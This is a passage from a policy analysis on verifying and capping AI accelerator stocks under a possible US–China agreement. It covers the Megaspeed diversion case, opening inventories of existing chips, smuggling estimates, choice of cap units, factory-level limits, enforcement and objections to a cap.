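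Investigators had looked at Megaspeed's records well before the press reports. According to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg's findings, reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. A ban by the designer evidently doesn't stop deliveries if server makers or resellers already have the chips.

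Nvidia made its own checks and told Bloomberg in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it had found there. It had also told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. A proper custody check would record the date, address and serial numbers for each visit so that someone else could repeat it.

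In November 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its trade blacklist over the risk of diversion to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says its checks found no sign of diversion. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and has said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

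Earlier that month, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census of the GPUs Megaspeed still has can't by itself reveal which ones have left. To find out, the law firm would have to compare the serial numbers it finds with the server makers' sales lists and account for every GPU that Megaspeed had sold, returned or scrapped. It would also need to count the GPUs at all sites at about the same time, or use the chips' cryptographic keys, so that nobody could show it the same rack twice.

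Remote location checks could help between visits. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a method that measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds, while a chip in a data centre near the server could respond in a few. The method can't locate chips that are switched off, so it is of little use during shipping and storage. Avellar suggests using it as a first check, followed by an in-person or video inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage or fake with AI.

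## Accounting for accelerators that already exist

Factory counts begin when an agreement takes effect, so they miss every accelerator made before then. By the end of 2025, designers had sold accelerators with as much computing power as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used less than a tenth of that. If governments limited new production without finding these chips, the chips' owners could still train very large models on them.

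### How large the stock is and who owns it

Many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were with server makers, in warehouses or waiting for power. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would have missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the total.

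The number of physical chips is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, was running 497,000 GPUs with the computing power of 781,000 H100s, or about 1.6 H100s per GPU. At that ratio, the world had about 13 million accelerators. The true number is probably higher, because many older TPUs and chips made for the Chinese market are weaker than an H100.

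The stock of AI accelerators tripled in 2025 and has since grown a little more slowly. Sales in 2025 were roughly 13.5 million H100-equivalents. Sales in 2026 should be about 34 million at the 2.5-fold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the stock should reach about 54 million by the end of the year. This projection fits the estimate of 23 million for Nvidia alone in 2026.

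Most of the stock belongs to a few American companies. These are approximate figures for the end of 2025, derived from Epoch AI's estimates:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
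| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. It probably also includes most of the chips smuggled into China.

An accelerator's owner and user are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, but both rented nearly all of them. Knowing who owns an accelerator also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

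### Why a tight cap makes old chips matter more

If the stock keeps growing at a steady rate, the share made in the past year is:

share made in the past year = 1 − 1 ÷ annual growth factor

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). At that rate, 70% of the stock a year from now would be new, compared with 60% at the current 2.5-fold rate. After three years at the 2.5-fold rate, chips from before the agreement would make up only 6% of the stock, and inspectors could almost ignore them.

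A cap would stop that growth, so the old chips would remain important for much longer. The next table starts from 54 million H100-equivalents and ignores chips that wear out:

| New production | Old chips' share after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 6% |
| Capped at the 2026 level of 34 million a year | 61% | 35% |
| Capped at 5 million a year | 92% | 78% |
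| Halted | 100% | 100% |

With a cap of 5 million, the existing stock would equal almost 11 years of new production. If inspectors overlooked a tenth of it, they would miss more computing power than the factories could legally make in a year.

### Koopmanschap and Barten's three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be under control. They divide this work into three tasks for governments: making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules. For each task, they ask how small a violation could become before the available methods stop working, and they call this size the enforcement breaking point.

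They expect monitoring of known chips to remain effective. Inspectors would watch each chip, so a lower limit on computing power would make monitoring more expensive, but it would still work. If monitoring left too much doubt, the authorities could cut power to the whole site.

In their view, new chips are also fairly easy to control because they come from a handful of factories. A secret factory would become more practical if less advanced chips were enough for a violation, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the secret data centres it supplied.

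Undeclared chips are harder to account for because inspectors don't know that the sites holding them exist, and smaller sites are harder to find. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, but two of the eight include no method for finding hidden sites.

Data centres stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

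| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

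The smallest of these would fit in a 12-metre container. It would still have more than six times the computing power of the 16-H100 clusters that would be monitored under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The evidence for a breaking point near 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from one satellite-image classifier. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that an intelligence agency, or anyone who put in more effort, might find smaller sites.

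Newer chips will make the search harder. By Epoch AI's power estimates, a Blackwell B200 uses about 40% less electricity than an H100 for the same computing power, so a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s needs less cooling if it uses B200s.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding existing accelerators. A constant load of 10 megawatts is visible to the power company, but cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals can have similar loads. An owner trying to hide accelerators could also generate power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

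### What "traced to an owner" means

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to judge how much could be hidden. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to their owners. These figures are in H100-equivalents, since they match Epoch AI's totals for computing power. The 15.7 million equals the combined holdings of the five large cloud and internet companies, CoreWeave and xAI. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese companies own 1.12 million and everyone else owns 3.36 million.

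Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and amounts to about 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. If the same share of a 54-million stock were missing, 2.7 million chips would be unaccounted for. Governments will have more chips to find each year they delay an inventory.

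"Traced" is also a generous word. Epoch AI didn't follow individual chips to these companies. Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. It then corrects for the lower prices that large buyers pay:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

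Here *h* is the large buyers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips than an estimate based on their spending would show. The difference between 3% and 6% is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so uncertainty about the discount alone could leave several large data centres' worth of chips uncounted.

Finding the buildings is a separate task, and outsiders are getting better at it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI database covering sites that together hold 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI compiled the database from satellite images, permits and company statements, without any power to demand records. But these are mostly very large sites whose owners haven't tried to hide them.

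### Is production tracking sufficient today?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking would be enough "as of today" to keep new chips under control. Their scheme would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They add that if this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

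The factory evidence supports Koopmanschap and Barten on the technical question, but they leave out legal and political obstacles and don't model how the United States and China would check each other. If China stayed outside an agreement, its factories would add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year at their 2026 rate, more than the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be hidden today.

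Tracking would also have to cover die banks and stored HBM from before the agreement. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of its 2025 sales year, including finished products, unfinished ones and raw materials. Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock excludes all of this inventory because Nvidia hadn't sold it.

Smuggling is the best evidence of what happens when governments know roughly how many chips a company made but don't track them after the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world stock, into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

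Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25%, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

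Production tracking is therefore enough for new accelerators only if every country that makes them takes part and inspectors follow each one to its data centre. It can't show where existing accelerators are. Koopmanschap and Barten treat hidden capacity as a separate problem and expect it to decide whether verification succeeds.

### Building an opening inventory

An opening inventory is a list of every accelerator that exists when the agreement begins. Governments would choose a date and require whoever held an accelerator on that day to declare its serial number, model, location and owner. Data centres would have to file, and so would server makers, distributors and warehouses, which may hold a large part of the stock. Designers and packaging plants would declare the unused dies and memory they held on the same date.

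Seven companies held 78% of the computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could cover most of it quickly using those companies' asset records. Covering the smaller owners would take much longer.

Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the designers' and factories' records:

unexplained chips = chips ever made − declared chips − chips proven destroyed

Suppose the records list 15 million accelerators, and owners declare 14.2 million and prove they destroyed another 300,000. That leaves 500,000 unexplained. Inspectors would trace each missing chip by its serial number, asking the first buyer who bought it next, and so on until someone produced it or couldn't account for it. The first step can be quick, since Gigabyte needed only days to trace the serial numbers linked to the Shanghai rack to a customer in Malaysia. Later steps will often end with a reseller that has closed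 or kept poor records.

Rapid growth makes this search easier. If the projection for 2026 is right, chips sold in 2025 and 2026 provide about 87% of the stock's computing power. Manufacturers should still have good records from those years, and most of the Nvidia chips sold then have built-in cryptographic keys that older models such as the A100 lack. Inspectors could leave the oldest chips until last.

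Another check is to compare countries' customs records. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at about $34,000 per accelerator, it would be about 94,000 accelerators. Some of it could be ordinary servers or classification errors, but an inspectorate would know which importers to ask about the gap.

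Site checks would show whether declared chips were there. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database would be a natural place to start. If the remaining 56% of a stock of 54 million H100-equivalents were in sites averaging 10,000 each, inspectors would have about 3,000 more to visit. They couldn't visit them all in the first year, so they would have to visit a random sample of the smaller ones. As with the census of Megaspeed's GPUs, they would need to check an owner's sites at about the same time.

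### Amnesty and resale

People who obtained chips illegally won't declare them if a declaration leads to prosecution. An amnesty could let them keep using the chips at a monitored site if they registered them within, say, six months. After that, inspectors could confiscate any unregistered chip. The offer should cover only chips bought before governments announced it, since it would otherwise encourage a last round of smuggling.

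For chips in China, the main legal risk falls on the people who supplied them. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, but a serial number could lead American prosecutors to the company that diverted the chip. The United States would have to promise not to use the inventory to prosecute suppliers. That concession would be difficult because it would forgive some of the largest known violations of US export controls.

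Governments could also buy the chips. Buying the smuggled stock would cost $16.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's central estimate of its size and a price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent. That is small compared with the almost $1 trillion a year that companies were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Owners who valued the computing power more than the money would still refuse to sell.

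Once an accelerator is on the register, the seller and the buyer should both report any resale. The seller would remain responsible for the chip until the buyer confirmed the purchase, which would give the seller a reason to report the sale. This rule would need to cover small sales too. Press investigations in 2024 found more than 70 dealers in restricted chips in China, and one dealer said companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. An order of 300 H100s is almost 19 times the draft treaty's limit.

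### How long old accelerators last

No one has published a reliable survey of how long AI accelerators last. Epoch AI says only that they generally last several years and that the exact lifetime is controversial. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because the stock has grown so fast that retirements make little difference.

Accelerator failures are common in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, if each fault had permanently disabled a different chip, about 8% of the chips would have failed in a year. The real loss was probably lower, since technicians can restart or repair many faulty GPUs.

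Owners usually retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. Cloud companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, but a Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. Demand for older chips was strong in 2026 too. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI opened in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its small 2022 fleet in 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026.

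If an agreement began in January 2027 and every accelerator lasted exactly six years, the existing stock would still have 88% of its computing power at the end of 2030, because so much of it dates from 2025 and 2026. The last of it would be gone by the end of 2032, or 2034 if chips lasted eight years. If chips instead failed at random at 8% a year, about half would still work after eight years.

A production cap would probably keep accelerators in use longer. Owners who couldn't buy replacements would repair old accelerators, take parts from broken ones and accept higher electricity bills. Chips stored without power would wear out more slowly, so someone planning to leave the agreement later could keep a hidden reserve.

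Owners can also remove chips from the register by reporting them as retired. If they reported 8% of a stock of 54 million H100-equivalents as broken in the first year, they would remove 4.3 million, almost as many as factories could make under a cap of 5 million. Inspectors would have to check accelerators reported as broken as strictly as rejects at a packaging plant.

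## Setting a production cap and enforcing it

An opening inventory would show how much computing power already exists, and a production cap would limit how much factories add each year. Governments running a cap would have to choose a unit, set a yearly total, divide it among countries or designers, turn each share into limits at particular factories, and respond when someone exceeds a limit. Two published proposals include production caps, but neither gives a number.

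### What the proposals specify

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains two powers over production. Paragraph 2 halts AI chip production at any plant that inspectors can't track, until the treaty's technical body declares the monitoring acceptable. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. Paragraph 7 lets the treaty's Executive Council limit total annual production. The limit should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but the draft leaves the figure to the council.

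Unlike the automatic halt in paragraph 2, the annual limit is optional and could be hard to adopt. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and there would be no limit unless both agreed to one. Governments that wanted a dependable cap could write the first limit into the treaty and keep it in force until both members agreed on another.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that producing countries allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above a set level. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its data could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. The paper lists the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as example participants,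 but not China.

Some plans with similar names limit something other than chip production. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that don't comply with international safeguards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold, regardless of how many chips factories make.

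Governments could instead ban all new AI chips. The treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, suggest this if tracking production and preventing smuggling isn't feasible.

A cap seems technically achievable fairly soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates comprehensive production controls as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

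### Choosing the unit

A cap on the number of accelerators is the easiest kind to understand, but it is also the kind that improvements in chip performance most easily undermine. One Rubin, released in 2026, has 8.8 times the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100, released in 2022, which is an improvement of about 72% a year. If a cap allowed 565,000 accelerators a year, and all of them were Rubins in the first year, they would supply 5 million H100-equivalents that year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the same number of accelerators would supply 8.6 million in the second year, 15 million in the third and 26 million in the fourth. The fourth year's output would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total production in 2026.

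Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of ballistic missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, which made it harder to evade the limits by building fewer, larger ships.

Caps set in other units also loosen as chips improve, by different amounts. The next table shows what a limit that would have allowed exactly 1 million H100s in 2022 would allow if used entirely for Rubins. It ignores packaging losses and assumes a 70% die yield for both chips.

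| What the cap limits | Allowance | Rubins it permits | H100-equivalents | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 million | 1 million | 8.8 million | 72% |
| Total TPP | 15.8 billion | 113,000 | 1 million | None |
| HBM capacity | 80 million GB | 278,000 | 2.5 million | 25% |
| Packaging (interposer) wafers | 37,000 | 593,000 | 5.2 million | 51% |
| Logic wafers | 22,700 | 500,000 | 4.4 million | 45% |

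HBM capacity looks like the best physical unit for a cap, but only because designers more than tripled the memory in each accelerator over those four years. A cap on gigabytes of HBM would encourage them to put less in each accelerator.

Total TPP is the best unit for the cap because it is the only one in the table that stays fixed, but governments would still have to define it carefully. The draft treaty describes an H100-equivalent either as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or as a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for the H100, but a newer chip built for 4-bit arithmetic can score much higher on the second. Rubin's TPP is about 140,000 at its training speed and 200,000 at its inference speed, so a cap of 5 million H100-equivalents would allow 565,000 Rubins if governments used the training speed, or about 400,000 if they used the inference speed.

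Some American export-control analysts also focus on total computing power, but for different reasons. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that export rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind.

### Setting the yearly total

The yearly total determines how large the world's stock of accelerators eventually becomes. If production stays constant and chips wear out, the stock settles at:

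eventual stock = yearly total × average lifetime

With a cap of 5 million H100-equivalents a year and a chip lifetime of six years, the stock would eventually fall to 30 million, from a projected 54 million at the end of 2026. If instead 8% of chips failed each year, the average lifetime would be 12.5 years and the stock would eventually rise to 62.5 million. Nobody yet knows how long the chips will last, so the same cap could greatly reduce the stock or modestly expand it.

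Governments could avoid guessing by linking the total to chips that owners prove they have destroyed:

yearly total = computing power destroyed + permitted growth

The draft treaty would supply the evidence, because it treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. But retirements will come in waves. If every chip lasted six years, the roughly 34 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 would all need replacing in 2032. Governments would probably want to spread the replacements over several years so that factories didn't need to keep enough capacity for the peak.

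*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on forecasts of legitimate use. Forecasting legitimate demand for computing power would be much harder, since buyers currently want more than factories can supply.

A low total would also give governments more time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. If the lagging country secretly restarts, it uses the extra computing power to catch up faster. In the main example, where computing power doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it begins two years later. Deterring a secret restart therefore requires more monitoring as the pause continues, and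 after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

Under a production cap, the time a cheater needs to catch up would barely shrink. A cap of 5 million a year would expand a stock of 54 million by 19% in two years, compared with a sixteenfold increase in Gan's example. By the same formulas, the cheater would still need more than 11 months. The exact number of months means little because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The direction of the effect is more credible, since a cheater with more hardware should need less time.

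### Dividing the total

Dividing the cap among countries is likely to be the hardest part to negotiate. Chinese designers will supply about 1.3 million of the 34 million H100-equivalents made in 2026, or 4%. If governments divided a cap of 5 million in proportion to past output, China would get about 190,000. If China and the United States each took half, China could make almost twice as much as in 2026, while non-Chinese production would fall by more than 90%.

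The shares matter even more in the long run because old chips wear out, so each country's share of new chips gradually becomes its share of the whole stock. Equal shares would give the two countries equal stocks within one chip lifetime, perhaps six to eight years, while shares based on past output would leave China far behind indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. American governments have been just as reluctant to give up first place, so any workable division would probably have to change over time.

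Governments also have to decide whether a chip counts against the country that makes it, designs it or uses it. If quotas were assigned by where chips are made, most would go to Taiwan, although American companies design and buy most of the chips. The US diffusion rule of January 2025, which never took effect, divided supply by destination. It was meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users and sharply limit sales outside a small group of allies, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. Where the chips are installed matters most if the cap is meant to prevent one country from pulling ahead.

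Each government could divide its country's share among chip designers by giving them quotas based on past sales or by auctioning the quotas. Quotas based on past sales would favour Nvidia and leave little for start-ups. An auction would let new designers bid and raise money to compensate companies that lost business. Designers could also trade their quotas. Trading between rival countries would be riskier, because a rich country could buy up the other's allowance.

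Trading might also help with consumer chips, which would be outside the cap. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario for a US–China agreement, suggests a cap-and-trade system or redesigned chips if consumer hardware production heads towards about twice its current level.

### Converting the cap into factory limits

Suppose governments agree on a hypothetical cap of 5 million H100-equivalents for one year, and designers use all of it for Rubin accelerators. Converting this cap into wafers assumes that 98% of packages work, 70% of processor dies work, 16 packages fit on an interposer wafer and 63 dies fit on a logic wafer.

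| Limit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 5 million × 15,824 | 79 billion |
| Finished packages | 79 billion ÷ 140,000 | 565,000 |
| Packages started | 565,000 ÷ 0.98 | 577,000 |
| HBM4 stacks | 577,000 × 8 | 4.6 million |
| Interposer wafers | 577,000 ÷ 16 | 36,000 |
| Working processor dies | 577,000 × 2 | 1.15 million |
| Logic wafers | 1.15 million ÷ (63 × 0.70) | 26,000 |

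Nvidia would use up this allowance in less than eight months at its late-2026 rate of 72,000 Rubins a month. If TSMC reaches 130,000 interposer wafers a month, its packaging lines could process the year's 36,000 wafers in about eight days. Governments would therefore need monthly or weekly limits as well as a yearly one.

The limits at earlier stages have to allow for production time, because logic wafers that a foundry starts after June mostly count towards the next year's cap. They also have to allow for changes in yield. If the die yield rose from 70% to 75%, the same 26,000 wafers would supply enough dies for 605,000 Rubins, 7% more than the cap allows. The packaging plant would have to stop at 565,000 and store the surplus dies in a declared die bank, and the inspectorate would reduce the next year's wafer limit to match.

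The part limits also depend on which products designers choose, since Google's TPU v7 needs almost four times as many HBM stacks as Rubin for the same computing power. An inspectorate could set the TPP quota first, ask each designer which products it will make, and then calculate how many stacks and wafers each product needs. If a designer switched products during the year, the inspectorate would recalculate the part limits and leave the TPP quota unchanged. Google could then replace TPUs with a faster model but would have to make fewer units.

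### Stopping excess output

These estimates of how quickly each stage could stop production come from normal production times, since nobody has tested such an order:

| Stage | Who could stop work | When deliveries would stop | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test and shipping | Test companies, designers, customs authorities | Within days | Almost nothing |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | In about eight weeks, or days if the plant also holds unfinished packages | Nothing if the order names a product; some server and network chips if it closes a line |
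| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | In eight weeks, plus the time to use up stored stacks | Some server and network chips |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | In about half a year, plus the time to use up stored dies | Nothing if the order names a product; phone and PC chips if it closes a line |
| EUV servicing | ASML | In six months to a year, or later | All kinds of leading-edge chips and some memory |

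Packaging and final test are therefore the best places to stop an overrun that has already begun, and the foundry is the best place to prevent an overrun months in advance. Withdrawing EUV service would be too slow and too broad for an ordinary breach, but it might help against a government that had ordered its factories to ignore the cap.

Companies can choose to stop work, but only governments can force them to. Taiwan has authority over most packaging and wafer production, and South Korea over most HBM. The United States has influence over the largest designers. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that in March 2026 US officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, but could still change or drop it. Such a permit system could hold back finished accelerators within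 days, but it wouldn't cover those sold within the United States.

The response to an overrun should depend on its cause. If better yields caused a small excess and the company reported it, the inspectorate could hold the extra packages and subtract them from the next allowance. A hidden batch would justify a larger deduction, fines and closer monitoring.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for disputes between governments. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the government must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

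These deadlines are short for a treaty, but TSMC's packaging lines could process more than half the example's yearly allowance in five days if they had enough dies and memory. An automatic hold on shipments during the dispute would solve this. The larger weakness is that the council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own factories. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's independent intelligence gathering.

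As a last resort, the draft lets a country take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against another country that violates the treaty in order to develop superintelligence. Overproduction at a chip factory wouldn't justify such actions by itself, because governments would also need credible evidence that the extra chips were meant for developing superintelligence.

### New factories and withdrawal

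A company that built a new packaging plant or foundry wouldn't get a larger quota, so it would have less reason to build one. It might still build to replace an older plant or to prepare for the end of the agreement. Paragraph 2 of Article VI would bar any new plant from making AI chips until inspectors could track them.

Factories in 2026 already have far more capacity than a strict cap would use, and the annual limit in paragraph 7 would reduce their output but leave their machines in place. To make a breakout take longer, governments would also have to convert packaging and HBM lines to other products or dismantle some of them.

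A country that left the agreement with its factories intact could finish accelerators from stored dies and memory in about eight weeks and make new ones in about half a year. Taiwan and South Korea each have plants for logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. Either would still depend on foreign suppliers, including ASML, and the remaining members could cut off parts and service. China could also make complete accelerators, though far fewer.

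When a country leaves the agreement, the accelerators it has already installed would usually matter more at first than its factories. If the United States held 72% of a global stock of 54 million H100-equivalents, matching its share of the computing power added since 2022, it would have 39 million when it left, more than the world made in 2026. A production cap can limit how many chips a country adds after leaving, but it doesn't remove the chips it already has.

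The draft treaty tries to do that by requiring a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Current chips would need new security features for this, and any switch would be an attractive target for hackers.

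### The case against a cap

A strict cap would be very expensive. At $40,000 each, Nvidia's roughly 6 million accelerators in 2026 are worth about $240 billion, while the 565,000 Rubins in the example would be worth $23 billion. Scarcity would raise the price, recovering some of the lost revenue at customers' expense. Users would lose too, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones for medicine, science and everyday work. Accelerators already installed would keep working, so users would lose future growth rather than existing services.

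This drawback is a good reason to prefer monitoring how chips are used, if the monitoring can be made reliable. Scher and colleagues chose this approach in their draft, which allows production to continue under monitoring and keeps the annual limit in reserve. A cap becomes more attractive if inspectors can't tell permitted work from prohibited training, or if members fear that one of them will leave the agreement.

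Better algorithms could also make a cap less effective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After six years of progress at the low end of that range, 16 H100s could do what nearly 12,000 can do now. At the high end, this would take less than two years.

Barnett suggests restricting some AI research as well, which he thinks governments would probably need to do to restrain AI for more than a few months. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could interview them regularly, but secret government programmes would be hard to rule out. AI systems that could do this research themselves would make such restrictions much less effective. Without research limits, a cap would still usefully slow progress, though not stop it. If algorithms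 improved threefold in a year, a 9% increase in hardware would raise effective computing power 3.3-fold, compared with 7.5-fold if hardware grew 2.5-fold, its recent annual rate.

Suppliers would have strong reasons to resist or evade a cap, and Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before it took effect. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that restricting American chip suppliers would favour their foreign competitors. The Act would give American buyers priority, but the argument would apply equally to a cap that left out Huawei. A cap that covered every producer would remove the foreign competitors' advantage.

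Governments could also pay companies to produce less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less. Payments would matter most to Nvidia and the packaging companies, since foundries and memory makers can sell much of their capacity to other customers.

NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control doesn't fit AI, which is a general-purpose technology, and that countries are actually competing over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. This is a fair criticism of capping AI models, but it is less persuasive against a cap on accelerators, which are one of those inputs and much easier to count than models. NIPP also thinks China would gain by slowing others while it sped up. A cap without reliable inspections in China would carry that risk.

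Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to accepting a cap. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down but also asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). China would have little reason to join a cap that came with a ban on buying chips, so negotiators would probably have to offer it a share of the permitted production.
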